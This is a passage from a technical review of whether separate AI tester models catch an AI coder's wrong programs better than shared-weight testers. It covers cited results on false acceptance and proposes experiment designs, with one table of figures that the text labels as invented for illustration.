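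Correct answers can also fail to help if the coder almost never produces them. Chauhan and colleagues trained only on tasks that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight. The model misread the corrective tasks by counting from zero on nearly every attempt, so few of them qualified. In one six-round run, this error barely changed. GRPO has a similar limit, since the coder learns nothing from a test that every program in the group fails.

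### Pairing coders with testers from other families

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It studies programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite changes how a function behaves. Four models each wrote test inputs based on the release notes, then chose repairs from a menu of code fragments. The old program supplied the expected outputs for the tests.

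The table shows the percentage of wrong repairs that passed each model's tests, on the 21 tasks where every model wrote at least one valid test.

| Tests written by | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | qwen3.6-35b's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.0 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 2.1 |
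| qwen3.6-35b | 40.0 | 15.7 | 21.4 | 23.4 |

On average, 16.1% of wrong repairs passed when the same model wrote the tests, compared with 18.7% when a different model did. Both averages count every model equally as tester and as repairer, so neither gives extra weight to a strong tester or to a model with obvious bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tester's capability may matter more than its independence, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they planned the analysis after seeing the other results and had only 30–70 wrong repairs per model.

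The average also depends heavily on GPT-5.6-luna, whose tests caught all its own wrong repairs. Among the other three models, an average of 21.5% of wrong repairs passed when the same model wrote the tests and 15.6% when a different one did. The difference is clearest for qwen3.6-35b, whose own tests accepted 23.4% of its wrong repairs, while each of the other models' tests accepted 10.6% or less. These figures come from repeated attempts at only 21 tasks, so they don't show whether separate testers are better in general.

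The old program supplied every expected output, so the experiment only shows whether models overlook the same inputs. It can't show how often two models agree on a wrong output, which seems to be the main problem in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments.

Outside information had a much clearer effect. Of all the wrong repairs in the original menu for the main test tasks, 41.0% passed a check on typical inputs. When Chen and colleagues added one unusual input based on the release notes, only 6.5% passed. The release notes described what had changed, so Chen and colleagues didn't need a model to predict where a repair might fail.

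### Exchanging the testers in Code-A1

Code-A1 (Wang et al.) compared different combinations of coder and tester after training. It used the 3B models, sampled 16 programs and 16 test suites per problem, and chose the program that passed the most tests. Unlike in training, the tester saw only the task description. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs on the three Python benchmarks.

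| Coder | No tester | Untrained tester | Trained tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.84 | 65.13 | 65.82 |
| Trained | 66.15 | 67.45 | 67.81 |

When neither the coder nor the tester is trained, the same model writes both the programs and the tests, and its tests still raise the score by 4.29 points. Replacing the untrained tester with the trained one raises the score by a further 0.69 points with the untrained coder, and by 0.36 points with the trained coder.

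These gains show that the trained tester is better, but not that it is more independent. Training raised its share of correct tests by about 10 percentage points and its mutation score by about 7. A more accurate tester that catches more bugs should help with programs from any coder, and this one helped with both.

If sharing weights were a serious problem, replacing the untrained tester with the trained one should help the untrained coder more than the trained coder, because only the untrained coder shares its weights with the untrained tester. The untrained coder did gain more, but only by 0.33 points, and Wang and colleagues don't report error bars. The difference could also arise because the trained coder's programs leave less room for improvement.

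The single-model baseline would make a better comparison because, at 3B, its test accuracy and mutation score are both close to the separate tester's. Wang and colleagues could run both testers on wrong programs from both coders. With testers so similar in overall quality, a difference that depends on which tester is paired with which coder would be better evidence of shared blind spots.

### Measuring false acceptance at equal accuracy

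A separate tester can reduce shared mistakes, or it can only make agreement look more convincing. Suppose the coder solves 60% of tasks and correct programs always pass the generated tests. If wrong programs pass 10% of the time, a program that passes is correct with probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 94%

If shared mistakes let wrong programs pass 50% of the time, the probability is only 75%. A developer who assumes that separate models make independent mistakes might expect a higher figure. The risk is greater with two models than with one if the second model makes the developer less inclined to check.

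To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter needs to measure false acceptance, the share of wrong programs that pass the generated tests. The experimenter should identify wrong programs using tests that played no part in training. The testers should be equally accurate, or a better tester will look like a more independent one. The experimenter should also report how many correct programs each tester rejects, since a tester that rejects everything has no false acceptances.

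Matching the share of correct tests isn't enough, because one tester may write easier tests than another. The experimenter can check for this by having each tester judge wrong programs from its own coder and from an unrelated coder. These made-up figures show three possible results, as percentages of wrong programs accepted:

| Result of separating the models | Shared model, own programs | Shared model, unrelated programs | Separate tester, own coder's programs | Separate tester, unrelated programs |
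|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer shared blind spots | 30 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| A better tester overall | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| No real change | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

In the first row, the testers do equally well on unrelated programs, but the separate tester catches more of its own coder's mistakes. In the second, the separate tester is better on both kinds of program by the same amount, so the improvement comes from greater testing skill. In the third, using separate models has made no difference to the testing. One coder's bugs may be harder to catch than another's, so a tester from outside the experiment should judge the same programs as a control.

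There are good reasons to expect separation to help at least somewhat. The two models train on different responses and rewards, and a tester rewarded more for catching bugs may learn to look for cases that its coder still misses. Chauhan and colleagues show that different training can be enough to expose a mistake, even between models with the same origin. But two such models get most of their knowledge from their shared checkpoint, and the leaderboard results of Kim and colleagues suggest that even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes.

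The experimenter should repeat the measurement during training, because blind spots can grow after the models separate. The coder and tester will agree more often if the programs improve, but also if bugs that the tester never checks for become more common, and only the held-out tests would distinguish the two cases.
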